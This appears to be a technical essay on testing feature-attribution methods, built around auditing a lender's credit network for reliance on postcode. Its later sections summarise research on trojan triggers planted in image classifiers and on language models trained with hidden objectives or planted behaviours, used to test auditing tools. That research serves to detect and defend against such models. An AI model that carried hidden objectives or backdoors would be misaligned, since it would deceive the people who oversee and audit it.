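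### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model scores one feature above another, the ranking does too.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order. (This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of scores adding up.)

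The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, at least one model scores the first higher and at least one scores the second higher. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say rent above the district's rent level. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for every model, including one that scores the district's level higher, so it is not faithful to that model.

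They also give conditions under which the assumption holds. If swapping two columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in a model leaves its loss unchanged and swaps their scores. Every model in which rent scores higher than the district's level therefore has a counterpart with the same loss in which the district's level scores higher. If training treats the two columns alike and never produces exact ties, each column scores higher half the time.

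The argument about twins does not use correlation, so it also applies to two independent features with equal effects, although Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Correlation increases how far the scores can move between good models, as in the linear example. The order is most likely to flip when two features have similar importance, as their own experiments show. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on a dataset of breast tumours. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance had a *flip rate* of 48 per cent, close to the maximum of 50. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance had a flip rate of 2 per cent.

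They also trained 20 small neural networks on the tumour data. Of the 435 pairs of features, 380 had a flip rate above 10 per cent. When they kept one network and changed only the random rows used to estimate its Shapley values, the number fell to 47, so sampling noise explains little of the instability. However, the models also used different splits of training and test data. With boosted trees, fixing the split reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

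The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, who checked the main theorem with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof. This is strong evidence that the theorem follows from its assumption, but it doesn't show whether trained networks satisfy that assumption. Some of the experimental results also need checking. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, one table gives a flip rate of 48 per cent and another gives zero, apparently for the same settings.

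As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average absolute Shapley values over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie if the difference between two features is not statistically significant. If the difference between the two scores has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across models, getting the order right 95 per cent of the time takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models. For the two tumour measurements with the 48 per cent flip rate, this is about 120 models. The paper nevertheless reports no flips after averaging 50 models, probably because it had only 50 models to draw from, so there was only one possible average.

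This remedy averages scores, which Paillard and colleagues advise against. But they want the feature's importance in the best possible model, while Caraker and colleagues want its average score across training runs.

The theorem does not prevent an auditor from ranking the features of one fixed network. Sorting them by that network's own scores gives a faithful ranking, which is also complete if there are no ties, and there is no second model's ranking for it to conflict with. (The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does apply to a single network.) The randomness arises when the lender trains the network, so it does not make auditing that network for proxy discrimination a coin flip, as Caraker and colleagues describe it. If the network relies heavily on postcode, that reliance affects its applicants regardless of what another random seed would have produced, and two auditors who use the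 same method on the same weights should agree.

The theorem does matter if the finding is about more than that one network. A lender that retrains every month may need a new audit each time, and a claim about credit models in general requires evidence from many of them. Caraker and colleagues also point out that refusal letters could cite low income after one training run and high debt relative to income after another run on the same data.

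### Across small changes to the input

In 2019 Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can greatly alter its gradient-based attribution without changing the predicted class. This can happen because the gradient can change abruptly even where the output barely changes. For example, as x goes from 0.99 to 1.01, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises only from 0.99 to 1, but its gradient falls from 1 to 0.

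Integrated gradients avoids this jump, but it can have others. The lender described earlier offers the smaller of two limits, one based on income and one on property. If the income limit is £10,000 and the property limit is £10,100, the offer is £10,000 and integrated gradients attributes all of it to income. If the two limits are swapped, the offer is the same but integrated gradients attributes all of it to property. Leave-one-out with a baseline of zero attributes £10,000 to each limit in both cases, because setting either limit to zero reduces the offer to zero.

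If a model's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, scores based on removing features are also limited in how fast they can change. A leave-one-out score with a fixed baseline is the difference between two outputs. If the input moves by a distance h, each output changes by at most Lh, so the score changes by at most 2Lh. The same bound holds for Shapley values with a fixed baseline, since they are averages of such differences. Lin, Covert and Lee proved bounds of this kind for removal-based methods in 2023. In a deep network L can be very large, so the bound may be too loose to be useful in practice. With conditional replacement, the bound also needs an extra term, because the replacement values depend on the input.

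A test of this kind should compare only inputs that get nearly the same prediction. If a higher rent moves an applicant's risk from 8 to 31 per cent, her scores should change, and complete scores have to, because they add up to a different total. Including her would penalise a method for responding correctly. Requiring only the same predicted class is too weak, since the class can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.51. An auditor could proceed as follows:

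1. Choose changes that should not matter, such as rounding rent to the nearest £10 or slightly brightening a photograph.
2. Keep the altered inputs whose output moves by less than a set limit, such as half a percentage point.
3. Recalculate the scores and record how often the top feature stays the same.
4. Score the original input several times with new random draws, to see how much of the change is sampling noise.

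A change in the scores can be correct even when the prediction is unchanged. In the loan-limit example, the limit that determined the offer did change from income to property.

### Revealing more features

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) give an example in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. An image classifier still labels a photograph of a goldfish correctly when it is shown only the quarter of the image with the highest Shapley values. Revealing one more patch changes the label to "axolotl", a kind of salamander.

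Xue and colleagues call a selected set of features stable if the prediction stays the same no matter which other features the auditor reveals. With 16 of 64 patches selected, there are 2⁴⁸ possible additions, about 280 trillion, which is too many to check. They therefore also define a weaker property, which requires the prediction to stay the same when the auditor reveals any r or fewer additional features.

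*Multiplicative smoothing* makes this property provable by changing the model. It runs the original network on many randomly masked copies of the input, each feature staying visible with probability λ, and averages the outputs. Revealing one more feature affects only the copies in which that feature is visible, so it changes each class's average probability by at most λ. After r additions, the leading class has lost at most λr and its closest rival has gained at most λr. The prediction is therefore safe while 2λr is smaller than the gap between them, so

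r = (probability of the leading class − probability of the next class) / 2λ

With a gap of 0.6 and λ = 0.25, r is 1.2, which guarantees stability for one added feature. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee covers at most two added features when λ = 0.25 and at most four when λ = 1/8.

A larger guarantee requires a smaller λ, which hides more of the input and makes the predictions less accurate. Xue and colleagues found that a convolutional network, ResNet50, lost much more accuracy than an image transformer or the language model RoBERTa. They chose the masks so that 64 runs per prediction give the exact average. The guarantees are also conservative. When the researchers searched for additions that would change the prediction, they often found none until they had revealed up to half of the image. The main drawback for an auditor is that the guarantee covers the smoothed model, which the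 lender probably does not use.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid this problem by estimating how often the original network's prediction survives. Their *stability rate* is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. The auditor draws N additions at random and counts the successes. To get within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

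N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, this is 3.00/0.02, or 150 runs, however many features the input has. If the prediction stays the same after 141 of the 150 additions, the estimate is 94 per cent and the auditor can report a true rate of at least 84 per cent. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number of runs to nearly 15,000.

Additions of the maximum size dominate the stability rate because there are so many of them. Suppose an image has 196 patches and the auditor has selected 49. With r = 10, about 93 per cent of the possible additions contain exactly ten patches, so the rate shows almost nothing about the effect of revealing a single patch. But only 147 patches remain, so the auditor can test each one individually.

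Jin and colleagues also use sampling to test whether every addition preserves the prediction. If 22 random additions all preserve it, they can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that at most 10 per cent of additions would change it. They call this certifying "hard" stability, but the test can miss rare failures that multiplicative smoothing would rule out.

One study tested three image networks on 2,000 photographs and RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets, selecting the top quarter of features for each input. On the photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than integrated gradients and another gradient-based method, and all four had higher rates than a random selection. On the tweets, the methods' rates were hard to distinguish. Masked photographs are unusual inputs, so a low rate may partly reflect how a network handles missing patches.

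Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. The improvement was largest for the two convolutional networks. Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing moves a lower bound on the rate closer to 1. With λ = 0.5, for example, a bound of 0.8 becomes 0.9. The experiments are better evidence that the rate itself rises, because a higher lower bound does not prove that it does.

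### Why stability is not correctness

A method that gives every feature a score of 1 is perfectly stable across models and inputs, but its scores contain no information about the network. Xue and colleagues point out that selecting every feature is also trivially stable, because no features remain to be added. Any selection is stable if the network always predicts the same class, and smoothing turns a network into this kind of model as λ approaches zero. An auditor who reports a stability rate should therefore also report the size of the selected set and the rate for random sets of the same size.

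Even serious methods can be stable and wrong. Leave-one-out may give near-zero scores to duplicated evidence, such as the landlord's letter and the bank statement, for every retrained model and every slight rewording. A developer who has built a model to hide discrimination from Shapley values would want the low score for race to be as stable as possible.

Attribution scores can differ between two equally good networks without any error, because the networks can rely on different columns. The scores have to agree only when the network, the input and the method's settings are all the same. If KernelSHAP ranks postcode first in one run and seventh in another under those conditions, the auditor should increase the number of samples until repeated runs agree.

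## Testing attributions against known answers

A stable score can still be wrong, and nobody knows the correct scores for a real network. Researchers therefore design tests in which they know part of the answer. The simplest tests show only whether the scores depend on the network at all. Deletion tests show whether the scores predict how the network responds to masking. The most informative tests use a network trained to rely on a known feature.

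### Randomising the weights or the labels

An edge detector finds outlines in a photograph without using any network. Its output can still look like a convincing attribution, because people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that an edge detector would fail.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes two tests of attribution methods. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculates the attribution after each layer. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it fits more than 95 per cent of them. This network has only memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If its attributions match those of a normally trained network, they can't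 be explaining what the normal network learned.

Gradients and GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM hardly changed when the weights became random.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, randomizing the top layers reduced the rank correlation with the original scores to about zero. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the correlation stayed high, and the bird was still visible in the picture. Under both methods, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. If 80 per cent of an image is black and the other pixels' scores in two networks are unrelated, the rank correlation between the absolute scores is still 0.98, because the black pixels score zero in both networks.

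Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may explain some of the failures. If a picture contains only one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, which a correct map for the trained network should also highlight. The maps for the two networks then look alike even if the attribution method works correctly.

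They designed tasks without this problem. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit was missing. In another, each input was a pair of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and for the trained network it highlighted the espresso. The evidence consists mainly of example maps and covers only guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients, but it shows that whether a method passes the test can depend on the task.

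An auditor should therefore run the weight test on the audited network with its own inputs. If the maps don't change, they can't support a claim about what that network learned. A change shows very little, since a method that calculated meaningless numbers from the weights would also pass.

### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a *deletion curve*, the auditor removes features from one input, highest score first, and records the network's output after each removal. If the scores are good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An *insertion curve* starts with everything removed and restores the highest-scoring features first, so a large area is better. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write the insertion area as

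(1/d) Σ c(i)

where d is the number of features and c(i) measures how close the output is to the original when only the top i features are present.

Suppose a network gives the label "boat" a probability of 0.9 for an image divided into four patches. Removing the patches one at a time, from highest attribution score to lowest, reduces the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.2. Removing them in a random order reduces it to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.45. The average is lower when the scores set the order, so they predicted the effect of removal better than chance.

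By convention, removed pixels are black for the deletion curve and blurred for the insertion curve, but definitions vary. The deletion formula in Møller and colleagues removes the lowest-scoring features first, so it is the insertion curve read backwards if both use the same replacement. An auditor comparing published areas under these curves needs to check the removal order as well as the replacement.

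The main flaw, as with free shuffling, is extrapolation. The network's training data probably included no lakes with black squares in them, so its output may fall because of the square rather than the missing boat. A method can then get a good area score by finding the patches whose removal disrupts the network's output most.

Møller and colleagues also train a second network to produce rankings with a large insertion area, so the method is optimised directly for the test. A large area is therefore not independent evidence that the ranking is right. The ranking's success on other measures, including the weight-randomisation test, is more informative.

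### Making the masked inputs less strange

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. The researcher scores the pixels of every training and test image, replaces a share of the highest-scoring pixels with a constant, and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images that contain the constant, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. On several large image datasets, removing the pixels chosen by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones. Removing the pixels chosen by two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages squared gradients and one that takes the variance of the gradients, reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

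Like LOCO, ROAR evaluates a retrained network instead of the original. A correct attribution can therefore look worthless if the retrained network gets the same information from other pixels.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, and also warn that a mask can leak information about the class. If a mask removes a bird exactly, it leaves a bird-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognise.

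For language models, an alternative is to mask tokens at random. A test that Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024 keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, zeroes the embeddings of the others, and measures how much the next-token distribution changes. An attribution method rates better if the change is small. A second version mostly removes the high-scoring tokens instead, and a method then rates better if the change is large.

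Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this test favours methods with high average scores, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and achieved 0.132 in the keeping test, a better result than gradients, which kept 21 words and achieved 0.087.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to the same power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36 without changing their order. Huang and Chan then repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent.

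Huang and Chan compared eight methods with random scores on two language models, Llama and Mistral, using five datasets. In the keeping test, all eight beat random scores on average, though mostly when more than half of the tokens were kept. In the removal test, random scores beat three of the eight on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan's own method had the best average in the removal test on both models, but on one model three other methods have a higher average if a single dataset of yes/no questions is left out. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but a zeroed embedding is still an unusual input, as the paper acknowledges.

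Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, change the model instead of the test. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B to reconstruct text in which a mask token replaced a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, so the model has learned to handle masked prompts. The developers report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

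This training does not settle what a removal score means. A perfectly trained model of this kind would respond to a mask by averaging over the tokens that could plausibly have been there, so, as with other scores based on conditional replacement, a passage that the model uses could score near zero. An auditor also can't train a lender's deployed model this way without changing it.

### Planting an artefact

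None of these tests compares scores with what the network relies on. Researchers can know what that is if they train the network to rely on a feature they chose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added an artefact to the training images of one class only, such as a hospital tag stamped on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. The other artefacts were a pair of stripes and a blurred background.

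To confirm that a network relied on an artefact, the researchers added the artefact to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85 per cent of these images moved to the artefact's class. Sound networks had to stay below 10 per cent for every class and artefact. The researchers then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marks only the artefact, using an index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. The table gives the results for images with a tag.

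| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, sound | Knees, faulty | Knees, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods found the tag in faulty networks, but their maps for sound networks looked much the same. For dogs, the gradient map was closer to the ideal tag map in the sound network than in the faulty one. An auditor who concluded from a highlighted tag that the network relied on it would often be wrong. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag, but in most cases it also highlighted the tag more strongly than the other methods did when the network ignored it. All four methods did poorly at revealing reliance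 on the blurred background.

An auditor who does not suspect the tag may examine images that lack it, and no map can highlight an absent tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on untagged images. For every method except guided backpropagation, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42. They conclude that the maps would not alert a user. By their own rule of thumb, however, these values mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The difference is hard to use as evidence of a fault, because two sound networks with different random seeds would also give different maps.

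They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and some participants were warned about possible artefacts. For the faulty network, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. The median was 2 only for participants who had both a warning and a tool that measures reliance on concepts the user names in advance.

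The researchers advise anyone who suspects a visible artefact to calculate attributions on images that contain it, for the class it may be linked to. But an auditor with a specific suspicion can check it more directly by adding the artefact to other images and seeing whether the predictions change, as the researchers did to confirm the fault.

### Information that a person may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this conclusion. They suspected that people overlook evidence in attribution maps that a network is faulty, so they tested whether a classifier could detect it. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple images of shapes. They then trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds using maps from 70 networks of each, and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each, where guessing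 would be right half the time.

Using a single map, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time when the artefact was a small square, 83 per cent when it was a stripe and 72 per cent when it was noise over the whole image. On images without the artefact, it was right 84 to 90 per cent of the time if they belonged to the affected class, compared with 59 to 69 per cent for other classes. Learning to rely on an artefact therefore seems to change how a network responds to a whole class, including images without it.

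Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity index. In their calculations, maps of pure noise scored 0.97 against the ideal map, almost as high as a perfect method. In their 2022 study, Adebayo, Muelly and others had estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.001, so the index must depend heavily on the images and on how the software calculates it. The classifier's accuracy, which was 51 per cent for noise, is easier to interpret.

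But the classifier learned from 140 networks whose artefact and condition the researchers knew. An auditor looking for an unknown fault in one network has no such examples. The result shows that the maps contain useful information, which is a good reason to look for better ways to read them, but it does not show the auditor how to extract that information.

### Implanted triggers

A *trojan* or *backdoor* is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted several in image classifiers. A smiley face anywhere in a photograph made one network classify it as "bullfrog" 96 per cent of the time, and a strawberry changed the label of a red wolf to "goose". They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs with such triggers and correlated each map with the trigger's true location,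 using an edge detector as a baseline.

On the two networks tested, a ResNet50 and a VGG19, occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. It slides a small cover across the image and records how far the output falls, so it is leave-one-out with patches as the features. Gradients, LIME, a sampling estimate of Shapley values, and two methods that ablate or permute features did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and KernelSHAP, did not.

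The measure probably favours occlusion, whose smooth blocks of high scores resemble a square trigger. A network may also need only part of the trigger, such as the eyes of the smiley face. The trigger covered about 8 per cent of the image in training. If the network used only a quarter of a trigger that size, a map marking exactly that quarter would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the full location. Even so, if a method is no better than an edge detector at finding a trigger that almost fully controls the output, an auditor has little reason to trust its maps. Casper and colleagues expect occlusion to miss very small features, very large ones and sets of features that act together.

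Yang and colleagues use triggers differently in their benchmark, BackX. They pair each image containing a trigger with its clean original, then restore the pixels with the highest attribution scores to their clean values. If the attribution method has found the trigger, the network soon returns to its answer for the clean image. The partly restored image lies between two images that the network handles reliably, so this test requires less extrapolation than one that turns pixels black.

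One study compared how well nine gradient-based methods found triggers in small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet images. Plain gradients and their variants were best on the small photographs, while integrated gradients and its relatives were best on the traffic signs and more consistent overall. GradCAM-type methods, which score coarse regions, generally did worse. More visible triggers were not easier to find. The results also depended on settings that papers often leave out. Ignoring the signs of the scores, for example, helped gradients find triggers.

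BackX leaves out occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which Yang and colleagues consider unreliable and slow. The benchmark therefore can't confirm or contradict occlusion's success in the other study. The two studies also address different questions about integrated gradients, which can be among the better gradient methods and still do no better than an edge detector.

### Language models with planted behaviours

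In a 2021 study cited by Adebayo, Muelly and their co-authors, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text classifiers. No attribution method was best in every case, because success depended on the task and the kind of shortcut. ContextCite located instructions hidden in prompts, which is also a planted test, but it tests whether a method can find a cause in one prompt rather than a habit learned in training. MIB, the benchmark for circuits, scores internal components.

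Other researchers have tested whole audits by planting habits in language models. In 2025 Marks and co-authors trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with planted behaviours for comparing tools for automated investigators.

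When a team succeeds using several tools, the result doesn't show how much each tool helped. To measure the value of prompt attribution, researchers would have to give it to some teams and not others, with the same models and the same amount of time. Prompt attribution could help only after a team had found a prompt that brings out the behaviour. Casper and colleagues make the same point about images, where an attribution method can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the auditor's data. They therefore focus more on methods that construct new inputs to provoke a failure.

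### A planted test for the lender's network

An auditor with the lender's training code can run a small version of these experiments:

1. Choose a column that should not matter, such as the weekday of the application.
2. In a copy of the training data, mark every loan from a Tuesday as a default. Train ten networks on this copy and ten on the original data.
3. Change the weekday to Tuesday in new rows. The predicted risk should jump in the first ten networks and stay almost the same in the others.
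4. Give the attribution scores of all 20 networks to a colleague who does not know which column or which networks have the fault.
5. Count how many faults the colleague finds and how many sound networks the colleague reports as faulty.

The number of faults found and the number of false alarms both matter. Suppose the colleague identifies nine of the ten faulty networks but also reports a fault in four of the ten sound ones. If one network in ten has such a fault in practice, only 20 per cent of the colleague's fault reports would be correct.

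Planted faults are usually stronger than natural ones, so the auditor should repeat the test with a weaker link, for instance by marking only a third of loans made on Tuesdays as defaults. The results apply only to faults of the kind and strength tested, so a method that detects dependence on one column may still miss a signal spread over rent, postcode and neighbourhood income. A model's owner can also make perturbation-based scores misleading, and a test on networks the auditor trained would not reveal this.

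## Choosing a method and wording the finding

People often choose an attribution method because it is easy to run. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners experienced with explanation methods. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, and the survey found 16 techniques in use. Eighteen people gave ease of use or good documentation as a reason for their choice, while ten cited rigorous research. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small, and only three people mentioned compliance with regulations, so auditors may behave differently. An auditor who has to defend a finding should choose a method by first considering the question the audit must answer and the access the model's owner grants.

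### From question and access to method

In the table, each column adds to the access in the column before it.

| Question | Queries only | With weights | With training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this model use the feature? | Edit the feature on many realistic inputs | Find candidates with gradients, then edit them | Also plant known faults to see what the audit misses |
| Would this output change? | Edit the input and run the model again | Same | Same |
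| Does the feature add information? | Conditional permutation, if the auditor has outcomes | Same | LOCO, or knockoffs for a long list of features |
| Does it cause the outcome in the world? | No attribution method | No attribution method | No attribution method |
| Which sentences led to this response? | Delete sentences and generate again, or use ContextCite if the interface returns probabilities | Relevance propagation for single tokens | Same |
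| Which components matter? | Not possible | Attribution patching to find candidates, activation patching to confirm them | Same |

If the auditor can name the feature, as with postcode, direct edits are the best choice at every level of access, because they measure exactly what the auditor will report. Attribution scores are more useful for choosing which of 1,000 features to edit.

The next table gives approximate costs for 1,000 features. A run is one pass of the network on one input.

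| Method | What it scores | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or relevance propagation | One prediction | 1 run and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, 200 steps | One prediction | 200 runs and 200 backward passes |
| Leave-one-out | One prediction | 1,001 runs |
| ContextCite | One response | 32 to 50 runs, if few sentences matter |
| ProxySPEX | One response | 20,000 to 80,000 runs |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders, fixed baseline | One prediction | 100,000 runs |
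| Exact Shapley values | One prediction | 10³⁰¹ runs |
| Attribution patching | Components, one prompt | 2 runs and 1 backward pass |
| Activation patching | Components, one prompt | 1,002 runs |
| Permutation, 1,000 rows, 10 shuffles | A dataset | 10 million runs |
| Conditional permutation, same size | A dataset | 10 million runs and 1,000 fitted models of one feature given the rest |
| Stability selection | A dataset | 100 trainings |
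| Knockoffs | A dataset | 1 training with 2,000 inputs |
| LOCO | A dataset | 1,001 trainings, or 5,005 with five-fold cross-fitting |

At a hundredth of a second per run, the 10 million runs for permutation take about 28 hours. Combining the features into 50 groups reduces this to about an hour and a half. If training the model once takes an hour, LOCO takes six weeks without cross-fitting.

### A worked audit: does the network use postcode?

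The numbers in this audit are invented. The lender's network takes 27 columns as input. The auditor can query the network and has 20,000 loans, with their outcomes, that were not used to train it.

The auditor first writes down the question of whether the predicted risk changes when only the postcode input changes, among applicants like the lender's own. The auditor also decides in advance that a change of at least one percentage point counts, and records that the lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above 20 per cent.

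Next, the auditor sorts the columns into nine groups by correlation and meaning. Postcode, rent and neighbourhood income form a housing group. Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, recommend reporting scores for groups like these. They simulated a linear outcome with 50,000 rows and 50 features, fitted four kinds of model, and repeated this 500 times. When the features were independent, four popular methods, including SHAP and permutation importance, ranked them almost correctly. When the median absolute correlation between features was only about 0.20, the typical rank correlation with the true order fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. The true order comes from the process that generated the data, so some of the gap may reflect what the models learned rather than errors in the scores. Cickovic and Serafino also suggest testing how the output responds to "what if" changes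 in the inputs, which is the auditor's next step.

The auditor draws 2,000 applicants and gives each one the postcode of another applicant with similar income, rent and neighbourhood income, changing nothing else. About 6 per cent of the lender's applicants have no such match, so the finding does not cover them. The predicted risk moves by at least one point in 412 cases, and 38 applicants cross the refusal line in either direction. The network always returns the same output for the same row, so only the new postcodes can have caused these changes. Repeating the test with five new sets of matched postcodes gives moves of at least one point in 398 to 431 cases.

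The auditor then measures permutation importance on all 20,000 loans, averaging over 20 shuffles. For the conditional version, the auditor shuffles postcodes only among applicants with similar values in the other columns. A second conditional method, which draws postcodes from fitted trees, gives nearly the same result.

| Test | Rise in loss | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode, marginal | 0.0120 | 0.0104 to 0.0136 |
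| Postcode, conditional | 0.0004 | −0.0003 to 0.0011 |
| Housing group, conditional on the other groups | 0.0150 | 0.0131 to 0.0169 |

As a control, the auditor plants a fault by wrapping the network in code that adds three percentage points to the predicted risk for a randomly chosen tenth of postcodes. The paired test detects the fault, and its count rises from 412 to 690. Both permutation scores stay almost the same because they measure changes in loss, and the added risk is unrelated to repayment. A lender that penalised postcodes arbitrarily could therefore pass an audit that relied only on permutation importance.

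The auditor also runs the conditional test on the other eight groups, making ten tests. If none of the groups mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. Six groups, including housing, have p-values below 0.001 and pass. The seventh p-value, for application details such as the weekday, is 0.03. This exceeds its limit of 0.05/4, or 0.0125, so the auditor does not list that group as informative. Postcode alone has a p-value of 0.26. The paired test needs no correction because a single changed output proves that the network uses postcode.

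### Reporting scores that disagree

The marginal score for postcode is 30 times the conditional one. Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for such cases. The analyst checks that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then compares their replacement rules and baselines, then measures the sampling error of each. The analyst should report a disagreement only if all of these match. The two postcode scores use different replacement rules, so they do not conflict.

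The low conditional score does not mean that the network ignores postcode on realistic applicants. Suppose a typical change in the paired test moves the predicted risk from 8 to 9.5 per cent. Even if 8 per cent was exactly right, the expected loss rises by only 0.0014. Since about a fifth of applicants are affected, the average rise is 0.0003, too small to detect with 20,000 loans. The high marginal score is also hard to interpret, because the auditor can't tell how much of it comes from unrealistic rows. The finding could read:

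> The auditor replaced each applicant's postcode with a similar applicant's and changed nothing else. The predicted risk changed by at least one percentage point in 412 of 2,000 cases (21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 22), and 38 applicants crossed the refusal threshold. The network therefore uses postcode. Shuffling postcodes among all applicants raised the loss by 0.0120, but this creates some unrealistic applicants. Shuffling them only among similar applicants raised it by 0.0004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The auditor found no evidence that postcode improves predictions once the other columns are known, but did not examine whether postcode stands in for ethnicity.

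### Wordings that the evidence does and does not permit

| Evidence | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Paired changes | "Changing postcode altered the output in 412 of 2,000 cases" | "Postcode caused 21 per cent of refusals" |
| A Shapley value of 4 points | "Compared with the average applicant, and with marginal replacement, postcode receives 4 of the 20 points" | "Moving house would lower her risk by 4 points" |
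| A conditional score near zero | "We found no evidence that postcode adds information" | "The network does not use postcode" |
| A LOCO near zero | "A network trained without postcode predicts about as well" | "Removing postcode would remove any bias" |
| A circuit found with one kind of matched prompt | "These components carry much of the effect of changing the letter" | "This is how the model decides on loans" |

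Sarpong and Commey collect claims, from published papers, that no standard attribution supports without strong extra assumptions. Examples are the claims that a feature caused a prediction and that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score.

An edit supports a stronger statement than a score does, because the auditor has changed the input. If changing one applicant's postcode lowers her predicted risk from 23 to 18 per cent, the auditor can write that the network would have placed her below the refusal line with the other postcode. Writing that her postcode caused the refusal would still claim too much, because a slightly lower rent might have had the same effect and an employee may have made the final decision.

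### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey also propose ten items that every study using attributions should report. The right-hand column fills them in for the postcode audit.

| Item | Postcode audit |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The deployed network's predicted probability of default |
| Features, grouping and display | 27 columns in nine groups, with signed changes |
| Baseline or reference data | 20,000 held-out loans |
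| Replacement rule | Matched postcodes, free shuffling, and shuffling among similar applicants |
| Sampling design | 2,000 applicants with six sets of matches, and 20 shuffles |
| Axioms satisfied | No completeness: the scores do not add up to a prediction |
| Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | 95 per cent intervals, with the random seeds on file |
| Sanity checks | Planted surcharge detected by the paired test only; no weight randomisation, for lack of access |
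| Faithfulness or stability | Counts of 398 to 431 in repeated tests |
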